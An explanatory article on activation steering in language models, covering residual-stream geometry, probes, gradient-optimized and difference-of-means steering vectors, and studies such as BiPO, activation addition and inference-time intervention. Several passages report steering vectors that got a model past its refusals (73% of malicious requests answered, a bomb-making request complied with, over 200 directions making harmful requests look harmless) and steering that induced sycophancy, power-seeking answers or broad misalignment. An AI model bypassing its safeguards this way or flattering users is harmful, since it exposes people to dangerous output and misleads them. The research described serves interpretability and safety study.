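# Activation steering in language models and what it shows about their representations

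## Activations, directions and three ways to change a model's behavior

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. In the simplest version, an engineer picks one layer of the model, adds the same list of numbers to that layer's output at each token, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Researchers began publishing such methods for language models around 2023, under names including activation addition, activation engineering and representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers and gives two reasons for the interest in these methods. Steering can control a model flexibly and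 with few resources, and it lets researchers test theories of how models represent human concepts such as honesty.

### From a token to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. To process the last token of the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first fetches the vector for "is" from its embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. At this stage the vector contains nothing about France. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, it has 4,096 entries.

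The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each block has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, so information about France can reach "is". The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and multiplies by a second matrix. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output of every attention and MLP layer so far. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, usually written h.

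After the last block, the model multiplies the final activation by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for each vocabulary token. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, and "Paris" should get one of the highest. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Later layers read the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries (after a rescaling step), and whatever an earlier layer wrote stays in those sums unless some layer writes its negative. A researcher who adds a vector halfway up the stack is doing what every layer does, and all the later layers read that vector along with everything else. The vector is likely to overlap with unrelated signals, because many units write to the same stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has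 four times as many internal units as the stream has entries, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many units have written to the stream as it has entries.

### Lengths, angles and directions

A vector with two entries is enough to show the geometry. The vector h = (3, 4) is an arrow from the origin to the point three across and four up, and its length is 5 by the Pythagorean theorem. Its direction is where it points, regardless of its length, so (6, 8) has the same direction as h and is twice as long.

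The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the dot product w·h is 1×3 + 0×4 = 3. Because w has length 1, this is how far h extends along w. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, here 3/(5×1) = 0.6, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

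All of this carries over to 4,096 entries, but the larger space has room for many more directions at right angles to each other. A plane has room for two, while a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 and for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Two directions drawn at random in that space typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. A model could in principle give each of a great many concepts its own direction, with little overlap between any two. The individual entries need not mean anything, because rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions.

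### Why researchers expected directions to carry meaning

This expectation predates the transformer. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) trained simple networks to predict a word from its neighbors, or the neighbors from the word, and kept the vector that the network learned for each word. Adding and subtracting these vectors could solve analogies. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", one computes biggest − big + small and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, which is "smallest". A famous example is king − man + woman, which gives a vector close to that of "queen".

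Suppose words are points on a plane, with "man" at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 3) and "king" at (4, 1). The step from man to woman is (0, 2), and the same step from king leads to (4, 3), where "queen" should be. The vertical direction represents gender and the horizontal direction represents royalty, so moving along one doesn't change the other. On a test of 19,544 analogy questions like this, one of the two architectures that Mikolov and colleagues proposed correctly answered 55% of those about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, counting only exact matches.

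The arithmetic works less well than it appears to, because the search excludes the words in the question. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) allowed those words in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, accuracy on the same test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. Usually the nearest word was one already in the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king." The step often points in the right direction but is too short to move away from the starting word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agreed that the standard test is flawed, built two better measures, and found that several popular sets of word vectors do encode regular relations.

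*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a good explanation of this regularity. It treats a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or not) and assumes that each attribute independently multiplies the chance of two words occurring near each other. The ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. In vectors that reproduce this logarithm, switching a given attribute adds the same vector to every word, and king − man + woman = queen holds exactly. Real text is noisier, but the model's predictions agree well with word counts from Wikipedia.

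That derivation covers word vectors, where each word has one fixed vector. A transformer's activations, by contrast, depend on all the preceding text, and Korchinski and colleagues offer the word-vector result only as a precursor to the linear structure that others have found in those activations. The general claim that language models encode concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) traces the early evidence for this hypothesis to word-vector arithmetic.

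### Prompts, weights and activations

People can change a model's behavior by intervening in three places. The easiest is the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. An instruction such as "answer politely" enters the model as additional tokens, and attention carries its influence to the tokens that follow.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. The developer trains the model further on examples of the behavior, nudging the weights so that the desired outputs become more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, and every variant is then a complete new model, which for the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 is very expensive to deploy. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns an addition to it:

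W' = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has almost 17 million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so there are only about 66,000 entries to train. For GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. A low rank also restricts the change, since at rank 8 the product BA can respond to only eight directions in its input and add along only eight directions in its output. This restriction seldom hurts performance. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind on datasets too large for its capacity. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own outputs, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

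The remaining place is the activation itself:

h' = h + αv

The vector v is the steering vector, and the number α is the steering strength. If h = (3, 4), v = (0, 1) and α = 2, the model continues its computation from (3, 6) instead of (3, 4). Setting α to zero restores the original model, and a negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The formula is the same addition that takes "king" to "queen", with an activation in place of the word and a steering vector in place of woman − man. A steering vector is also small. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 numbers, compared with about 3 million weights in a rank-1 LoRA and about 8 billion in the model itself.

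The strength of a push has to be judged against the scale of the model's activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among texts of the same kind. A typical entry varied by about 0.1 in a Llama model and by roughly 60 to 80 in Gemma, a Google model of similar size. A push that badly disrupts the Llama model could have no noticeable effect on Gemma, so they set the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length.

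### Reading a concept and changing it

The result depends on the choice of v, and an obvious candidate is a direction that can already be used to detect the concept. Researchers detect concepts with probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method, in which a researcher runs the model on texts labeled for some property, records the activations, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from them. A linear probe is a direction w whose score is the dot product w·h, and a high score counts as "present".

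The classifier's success shows that the representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, and Belinkov treats this gap as a main limitation of the method. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated the gap in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with a controlled experiment on small networks with pre-transformer architectures. They trained the networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' representations with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on networks trained with mixed tenses were at most two percentage points more accurate. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors.

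Even when a model uses a concept, the best direction for reading it can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a concept raises both entries of a two-entry activation by 2 on average, so the average shift between texts without the concept and texts with it is (2, 2). The first entry also varies more for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 4 against 1 for the second. The best linear detector discounts the noisier entry by dividing each shift by its variance, which gives (0.5, 2). Pushing along that direction moves the first entry only a quarter as much as the second, although the later layers may depend on both equally.

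Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three models by comparing directions taken from such detectors (probes) with the difference of means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. They scaled the pushes so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe ranked a random true answer above a random false one 96 to 98% of the time, but it steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference of means, even though the difference of means was a much worse detector. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

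*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split inside a single truth probe for a Gemma model. The experiment broke activations down into many learned component directions and removed some of them. Removing components that mattered for both the probe and the model flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for equally large sets that mattered only for the probe and 1% for random sets.

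Sometimes a probe can read a signal in a model's activations, but steering does not reliably change the related behavior. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that a Llama model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong in a long chain of reasoning. A probe could pick out these failures, but 29 steering set-ups failed to correct them, though a control experiment confirmed that the same code could steer refusals. However, the probe was weak, with an accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a signal in Gemma for whether an earlier gain or loss had been cashed in. The signal was readable even on new kinds of prompt, but pushing along its direction did not reliably change the risks the model then chose to take.

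Liu also cites work by Nadaf (2026) that found the opposite mismatch, in which steering succeeded where decoding did not. How well activation steering can control a model is therefore a separate question from what its successes and failures show about how the model represents concepts.

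## Finding a steering vector with gradients

Training a language model involves calculating, for each weight, how fast a score would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and training uses it to adjust the weights so that the score improves. The same calculation works on activations. A researcher can freeze the weights, choose a score for the desired behavior, and use its gradient to find an edit to the activations that produces the behavior, without knowing beforehand how the model represents it.

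### One edit per token

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used this idea to control GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in a version with 345 million weights. They paired it with a small classifier that estimates p(a|x), the probability that a text x has an attribute a, such as positive sentiment. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

so the best positive texts are those to which both GPT-2 and the classifier assign a high probability. The classifier can be a single layer with about 1,000 weights per attribute. For a topic it can be a mere list of words, scored by the total probability that GPT-2 gives them as the next token.

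Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the continuation should be positive. Adding one token takes five steps.

1. GPT-2 runs forward over the text. For each token, every attention head stores two vectors computed from the token's activation, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to select which earlier tokens to copy from, and the values are what they copy. Everything that the rest of the text can learn about "The potato" passes through this store, H.
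2. The run yields a probability for each possible next token. Since no choice has yet fallen, the method feeds in an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, and the classifier scores the result.
3. A backward pass works from the classifier's score back through the layers and gives g, the gradient of log p(a|x) with respect to H. The method then updates its edit, ΔH, which starts at zero: ΔH ← ΔH + s·g/‖g‖ᶜ. Here s is the step size, and dividing by a power of the gradient's length keeps the steps at a workable scale. It repeats this update 3 to 10 times.
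4. Each update also includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the unmodified model. Without some such restraint, the text soon turns into unnatural strings that merely fool the classifier.
5. GPT-2 runs forward again from H + ΔH, and the method samples the next token from a blend of the new probabilities and the original ones.

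The method can also generate several passages this way, discard the repetitive ones and use the classifier to pick the one with the highest score.

Human raters judged 47% of passages written with the updates to be on the requested topic, compared with 11% of unmodified GPT-2's. Fluency fell from 3.6 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The updates also made related words more likely even when they were not on the topic list, which suggests that the edit changed what the text was about. Sentiment was harder to control: the updates raised the share of passages with the right sentiment from 19% to 40%, but picking the best of several ordinary GPT-2 passages reached 41% without reducing fluency. Using both methods together reached 74%. In direct comparisons with CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights trained to follow topic and style codes, the combined method did slightly better on topic (56% to 50%)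 and slightly worse on sentiment (70% to 77%).

This method was slow. Generating a passage of 100 tokens ordinarily takes 100 forward passes. Ten updates per token add about 1,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, and generating several candidate passages multiplies these totals by the number of candidates. ΔH also can't be reused, because it is specific to one position in one text, so the search starts again from zero at the next token.

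### One vector per sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, searched for something more durable. They asked whether a single fixed vector, added inside a frozen GPT-2, could make it write a particular sentence from nothing but a start-of-text marker. For a target sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they started from a random vector z and followed the gradient for up to 500 steps to maximize

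log p(x₁|z) + log p(x₂|x₁, z) + … + log p(x_T|x₁ … x_{T−1}, z)

The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights and activations of 768 entries. The targets were 64 sentences from each of four kinds of text: film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. Recovery was close to perfect in the middle of the network. The BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences and reaches 100 for an exact copy, was 100 when the vector was added at every token after the attention layer of block 6, and 99.8 when it was added only at the first token. The score was 34 at the embedding and 7 just before the unembedding, where almost no computation is left to act on the vector.

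The vectors rely on what GPT-2 has learned about English, although they are large enough to store a sentence outright. A vector's 768 numbers take 1,536 bytes at two bytes each, while a text of 128 words takes about 900. When Subramani and colleagues tried to recover shuffled sentences and strings of random tokens, both came back less accurately than real sentences, and the random strings were worst. Eight searches from different random starts nearly always recovered the same sentence. The eight vectors lay close together, and their average also worked. But of 24 vectors drawn at random from a distribution fitted to 4,000 real ones, only 5 produced full sentences.

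Vector arithmetic links this work to later steering. The researchers took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews, found a vector for each sentence, and subtracted the average negative vector from the average positive one. Adding a multiple of this offset to the vector of a new negative sentence often reversed its sentiment without changing the rest. At 1.5 times the offset, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Turning positive sentences negative worked less well. "The taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5 times the offset, and became "the taste is unpleasant" only at 2 times. Overall, the method performed about as well as systems built and trained for the task, but methods adapted from machine translation did much better than either.

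*Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) credits this work with the first formal use of a learned steering vector. The method differed in practice from Dathathri and colleagues' because its search produced a vector that a researcher could store, average and add to other vectors. Once computed, the sentiment offset could be used on any number of sentences, though each sentence still needed its own search before it could be rewritten.

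### One vector per behavior

To remove that remaining cost, one can train a single vector on many prompts. The most direct objective keeps the likelihood from the sentence experiments and replaces the one target sentence with a set of prompts q and desired responses r:

maximize over v: the sum over all pairs (q, r) of log p(r | q, h + v)

Finding a steering vector with gradients uses the usual fine-tuning objective, with everything frozen except one vector. After training, the only extra computation at run time is one addition per token. Training can require very little data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) describes work by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), who optimized vectors on a single example. Vectors that steered a model toward writing insecure code could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, so their effect was much broader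 than the behavior in the example.

A weakness of this objective is that it rewards everything the desired responses have in common, including their length and tone. Training on contrasts reduces the problem. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, proposed bidirectional preference optimization, or BiPO, which adapts a method for fine-tuning models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each training example has a question q, a response r_T with the target behavior and a response r_O with the opposite behavior. Let Δ(r) be the amount by which steering changes the log-probability of a response:

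Δ(r) = log p(r | q, h + dv) − log p(r | q, h)

The loss to minimize is then

−log σ(dβ[Δ(r_T) − Δ(r_O)])

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The sign d is +1 or −1 at random. Take d = +1. A vector of zeros changes nothing, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. If v raises the log-probability of r_T by 10 and lowers that of r_O by 10, the loss falls to −log σ(2) = 0.13. A vector that raises both by 10 gains nothing, so whatever the two responses share drops out. When d = −1, the training adds −v and rewards the opposite behavior. This makes the vector usable in both directions.

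BiPO was motivated by a flaw in a common way of computing the difference of means, which compares activations on multiple-choice questions with opposite answers attached. If the model doesn't go along with an attached answer, its activation at that answer is a poor guide to the behavior. Cao and colleagues attached the answer "claim the gold without telling anyone" to a question about buried treasure, added the wealth-seeking vector this method produced, and let Llama-2-7B-chat continue, but the model recommended honesty.

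With about 300 to 700 training examples per behavior, BiPO gave a wider range of control than two such recipes. When asked whether it would want to be President of the United States, the unsteered model answered that it would not aspire to the role. At a steering strength of 2, it answered, "Yes, I would definitely want to become President". The largest gap was on malicious requests. The model answered none of the 100 test requests without steering or with either comparison vector, but it answered 73% with the BiPO vector. An attack that appends a nonsense suffix to the request succeeded 16% of the time without steering and 0% of the time when the BiPO vector was subtracted. But BiPO had an advantage here because its training examples included compliant answers written by a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing. The researchers report that the model refused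 to go along with the prompts used to make the comparison vectors, so those vectors may have failed more because of the prompts than because of the subtraction.

A vector trained on Llama-2-7B-chat also steered two other models fine-tuned from Llama 2. One was Vicuna, and the other was a version fine-tuned on Chinese data, which the vector steered even when the questions were in Chinese. Adding the power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors together increased both behaviors.

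### Varying a chatbot's warmth in a human trial

Since BiPO trains a vector to work whether it is added or subtracted, it suits experiments that vary a behavior by degrees. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used BiPO to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, through humor, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience. They trained 32 candidate vectors on about 16,000 examples and chose one for layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B. They then made five chatbots by applying this vector at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with steering strength, while coherence showed no significant trend.

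The trials used steering instead of written instructions partly because participants could get a chatbot to stop following an instruction. When users in simulated conversations asked midway for the opposite style, prompted chatbots shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. That test used steering strengths of ±1.5, stronger than any used in the trials, so it doesn't show how well the model would keep its style at 0.5.

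The main trial had 2,028 British adults talk to one of the chatbots every weekday for four weeks, and a second trial gave another 1,506 people a single session. On 100-point scales, people in the longer trial rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of these conversations had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health compared with the relationship-avoiding versions. Most of the effects on attachment and appeal peaked at a steering strength of 0.5, and the warmest chatbot put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025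 is at about 0.28 on the same scale.

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. People who talked to a warmer chatbot were therefore also talking to a more agreeable one, and we can't tell from the trial which of the two qualities they grew attached to. Companies that train models to be warm may well make them more agreeable too, so this matters less for judging products than for explaining the effect.

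### Searching without a target

The methods so far all need someone to specify the behavior. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, dropped that requirement. Their search looks for a vector of fixed length R that, added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form:

maximize ‖h_later(v) − h_later(0)‖ subject to ‖v‖ = R

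Here h_later(v) is the later activation when v is present, and the full objective combines the changes over all tokens. Each random start can end at a different vector, and the search can force new vectors to be at right angles to earlier ones. The search relies on models being robust to noise. A random vector of the same length usually does no more than reword the answer, so a vector that causes a large change far downstream probably changes something that the later layers respond to. A vector that is too short may do nothing and one that is too long may produce gibberish, but an intermediate length gave fluent and varied text in most of the examples tried.

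A vector trained on one arithmetic prompt made a small Qwen model from Alibaba reason step by step, and its accuracy on similar problems rose from 11% to 63%. The researchers also trained 32 vectors on a larger Qwen chat model, using a single request for bomb-making instructions. Most of these vectors only changed the wording of the model's refusal. Two led the model to treat the question as part of a fantasy game, and two made it actually comply. Subtracting one of the vectors that made it comply caused the model to refuse to explain how to tie shoelaces. These results are striking, but most of the evidence comes from reading a few conversations, and the method missed some subtler behaviors that the researchers had planted in a model.

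A linear approximation simplifies the search. For a small push v, the change at the later layer is roughly Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each entry of the later activation changes with each entry of the earlier one. If J multiplies the first entry by 3 and leaves the second alone, a push of length 1 has the most effect along (1, 0). In general, the best direction is the one that J stretches most, called its top right singular vector. Power iteration finds this direction without writing out J. It starts with almost any vector and repeatedly multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J (J with its rows and columns swapped). In the example, each round multiplies the first entry by 9 and the second by 1, so after three rounds (1, 1) becomes (729, 1), which points almost exactly along (1, 0).

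In a follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding*, vectors from the Jacobian approximation were the least promising at getting a Qwen model to comply with new harmful requests, and vectors from a method close to the original objective were the best. The post attributes this to the requirement that singular vectors all be at right angles to each other, which the model's own features need not be. The Jacobian also describes only very small pushes, whereas steering uses large ones. The full search can now be fast too, since an improved algorithm trained 512 vectors for a 7-billion-weight model in about 30 seconds on one chip.

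Some behaviors found by such a search do not reduce to a vector. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* reports training 20 LoRAs to change a Qwen model's outputs in new ways. Only five corresponded to a single interpretable direction that could steer the model.

### Why a working vector may not be the model's own

Optimization tends to find strong steering vectors because it adjusts the vector directly for its effect on the model's output. Unlike a comparison of activations at one layer, this accounts for how later layers process the added vector. But the objective doesn't measure whether the model ever uses that direction when it isn't being steered.

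A steering vector optimized with gradients can point in a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose an activation has two entries, where polite and rude texts differ only in the first and the second is always close to zero, and the later layers produce an amount of politeness equal to the first entry plus three times the second. The difference of means points along (1, 0), and a push of length 1 in that direction raises politeness by 1. The gradient points along (1, 3), and a push of the same length raises politeness by about 3.2. But most of the optimized vector lies along the second entry, which carries no information about politeness in real text.

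In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) began with a vector from the unsupervised search and looked for others at right angles to it with a similar effect. They found more than 800. *Deep causal transcoding* reports over 200 independent directions that make a model treat a harmful request as harmless. It seems more likely that many different vectors put the later layers in the same state than that a model keeps hundreds of separate representations of "write code" for its own use.

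Random vectors rarely do anything interesting, while trained ones often carry over to new prompts. This is good evidence that the later layers respond to the trained direction, but it leaves open whether the earlier layers ever write to it. A commenter on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* asked for a measurement of how far the method brings out behaviors that the model already has. Directions that the earlier layers never write to can still be useful to an auditor looking for hidden behaviors, and the follow-up to that work deliberately seeks directions that may never be active in the available data. But they are a serious problem for someone who wants to know how a model represents politeness, which is a reason to start from the activations that real texts produce.

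## Finding a steering vector by comparing activations

Four papers from 2023 replaced the gradient search with a subtraction. The researchers ran a model on text with some property and on text without it, recorded the activations, and computed a steering vector from the difference. This needs no backward passes through the model, so it works on any machine that can run the model. Wehner and colleagues call such methods input reading and the gradient searches output optimization.

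### The subtraction in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have two entries. At one layer, two polite texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two rude texts give (1, 1) and (1, −1). The polite average is (4, 2) and the rude average is (1, 0), so the difference of means is

v = (4, 2) − (1, 0) = (3, 2)

Adding v once to the rude text's activation at (1, 1) gives (1, 1) + (3, 2) = (4, 3), and the later layers continue from there. A steering strength of 0.5 would give (2.5, 2), and a strength of −1 would give (−2, −1), which is farther from the polite texts. The steered activation (4, 3) matches neither polite text. It lies one unit above the polite average because (1, 1) was one unit above the rude average, and adding v moves every activation by the same amount.

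If each rude text is a rewrite of a polite one, one can also subtract the polite activation from the rude one in each pair and average the differences. Here the differences are (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0) and (5, 3) − (1, −1) = (4, 4), and their average is again (3, 2). Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that no other fixed vector brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. In the example, (3, 2) gives an average squared distance of 5. Adding (2, 0) instead would match the first pair exactly but miss the second by (2, 4), for an average of 10. The proof covers only the activations, so the vector's effect on the model's writing has to be tested by experiment.

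### One pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used the smallest possible dataset, with one prompt on each side. Their method, activation addition, has few steps. To make GPT-2-XL more loving:

1. Take the prompts "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer.
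3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a steering strength, usually below 15, and add it at the same layer to the first tokens of the user's prompt.

This gives several vectors, one for each token position in the padded prompts. The edit directly changes only the activations at the start of the text and affects later tokens through attention, much as a prompt does.

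With this edit, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Another pair, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", turned an unrelated story about a friend toward weddings. These examples show that the method can work, but they are little evidence of how often it does, because Turner and colleagues tried different prompt pairs until they found ones that worked and printed the best of three continuations for each.

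A vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt put wedding-related words into more than 90% of outputs when added at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. It also improved the model's predictions on web text about weddings and barely affected accuracy on nearly 30,000 prompts that test general knowledge. Weddings may have been a favorable choice, though. In a separate test of single-word vectors at a fixed strength, most topics gained only 5 to 20%, with "art" an exception.

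### Why the second prompt helps

Subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations removes the large average that all activations at a given layer share. Without the subtraction, the steering vector would consist mostly of this average, which is common to all text. In the worked example, adding (50, 0) to all four activations would move the polite average to (54, 2), which points almost entirely in the shared direction. The difference of means would still be (3, 2).

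The blog post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) illustrates this with stories that ChatGPT wrote in different genres. The post averages GPT-2-XL's activations over each genre and finds the vocabulary words that best match each average. Fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With the overall average subtracted, fantasy gave words like "Elven" and "enchantment", and science fiction gave "cosmic" and "interstellar".

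The sports list was still vague, with words like "swirling" and "clenched". Subtracting the average over stories of several genres gave "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard" instead. So a well-chosen comparison can also remove something more specific, here whatever marks a text as a story. Subtracting "Hate" may also make the vector reduce hate as well as add love, if the model represents the two separately.

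Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, tested the removal of the shared average by itself. They replaced the opposing prompt with a sample of ordinary text:

v = average activation on target texts − average activation on ordinary texts

Subtracting the shared average is useful for targets that have no natural opposite, such as a genre. It also works for tasks. For example, a vector made from examples of countries and their capitals should make the model answer "England:" with "London". On six such tasks, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, scored 45.7% when the shared average was removed from the vectors and 29.2% when it was left in. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French, and the correction didn't help at every layer. Still, it seems likely that much of the benefit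 of subtracting "Hate" comes from removing this shared average rather than from the word's meaning.

### Choosing attention heads with probes

Activation addition edits the whole residual stream. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) makes a narrower edit to the outputs of individual attention heads, before these join the stream, to make the model more truthful. Its data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labeled question-answer pairs in total.

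LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights, has 1,024 heads. For each head, Li and colleagues recorded its output at the last token of every pair and trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and left the others alone. In each chosen head, they shifted the output o at every token the model wrote:

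o' = o + ασθ

Here θ is the difference between the head's mean outputs for true and false answers, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ. Because the shift is multiplied by σ, α = 15 moves each head's output by 15 standard deviations along θ. The total shift is constant for each layer, so a developer can also store it permanently in the model's bias terms, the constants a layer adds to its output.

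Li and colleagues used the probes to choose which heads to edit, but took the steering direction from the difference of means, which worked much better than the probe's own direction. The main TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, since a model could otherwise get full marks by answering "I have no comment" every time. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's direction and 42.3% with the difference of means.

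Steering doubled the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. With only 5% of the questions available for finding the vectors, LLaMA-7B itself scored 43.5%, below the 49.5% it scored with worked examples in the prompt. Stronger steering made the answers more truthful but also produced more refusals to comment, so the combined score rose and then fell as the strength increased.

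The vectors changed what the models wrote much more than how they ranked answers supplied to them. In the 5% test, accuracy at ranking a true answer above several false ones rose from 27.8% to 31.9% for Alpaca and from 25.7% to 25.9% for LLaMA-7B. The same vectors raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on three other knowledge tests by 1.5 to 4.7 points, so they captured something that isn't specific to TruthfulQA.

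### Stimulus sets and principal components

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) turned these techniques into a general program modeled on brain imaging. They divided it into reading, which finds a direction that tracks a concept, and control, which changes the model's activations along a direction.

To read a concept or behavior from a model's activations, researchers start with a set of texts, typically 5 to 128. For a concept such as happiness, they put each text into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of happiness in it, and record the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. For a behavior such as honesty, they use the same true statements twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and record the activation at each token of the statement. They then pair the activations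 and subtract one from the other in each pair.

Zou and colleagues usually take the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most, instead of averaging them. This doesn't require labels for which text in a pair contains more happiness. Researchers can later use a few labeled examples to determine which end of the direction means more happiness.

Principal components measure spread around the average, so they can miss a shift that the paired differences share. In the worked example, the differences are (2, 0) and (4, 4). Their average is (3, 2), but they spread around it along (1, 2), so that is the direction of the first principal component. For behaviors, Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by reversing the sign of every other difference. The points become (−2, 0) and (4, 4), which differ by (6, 4), so the first principal component points along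 (3, 2).

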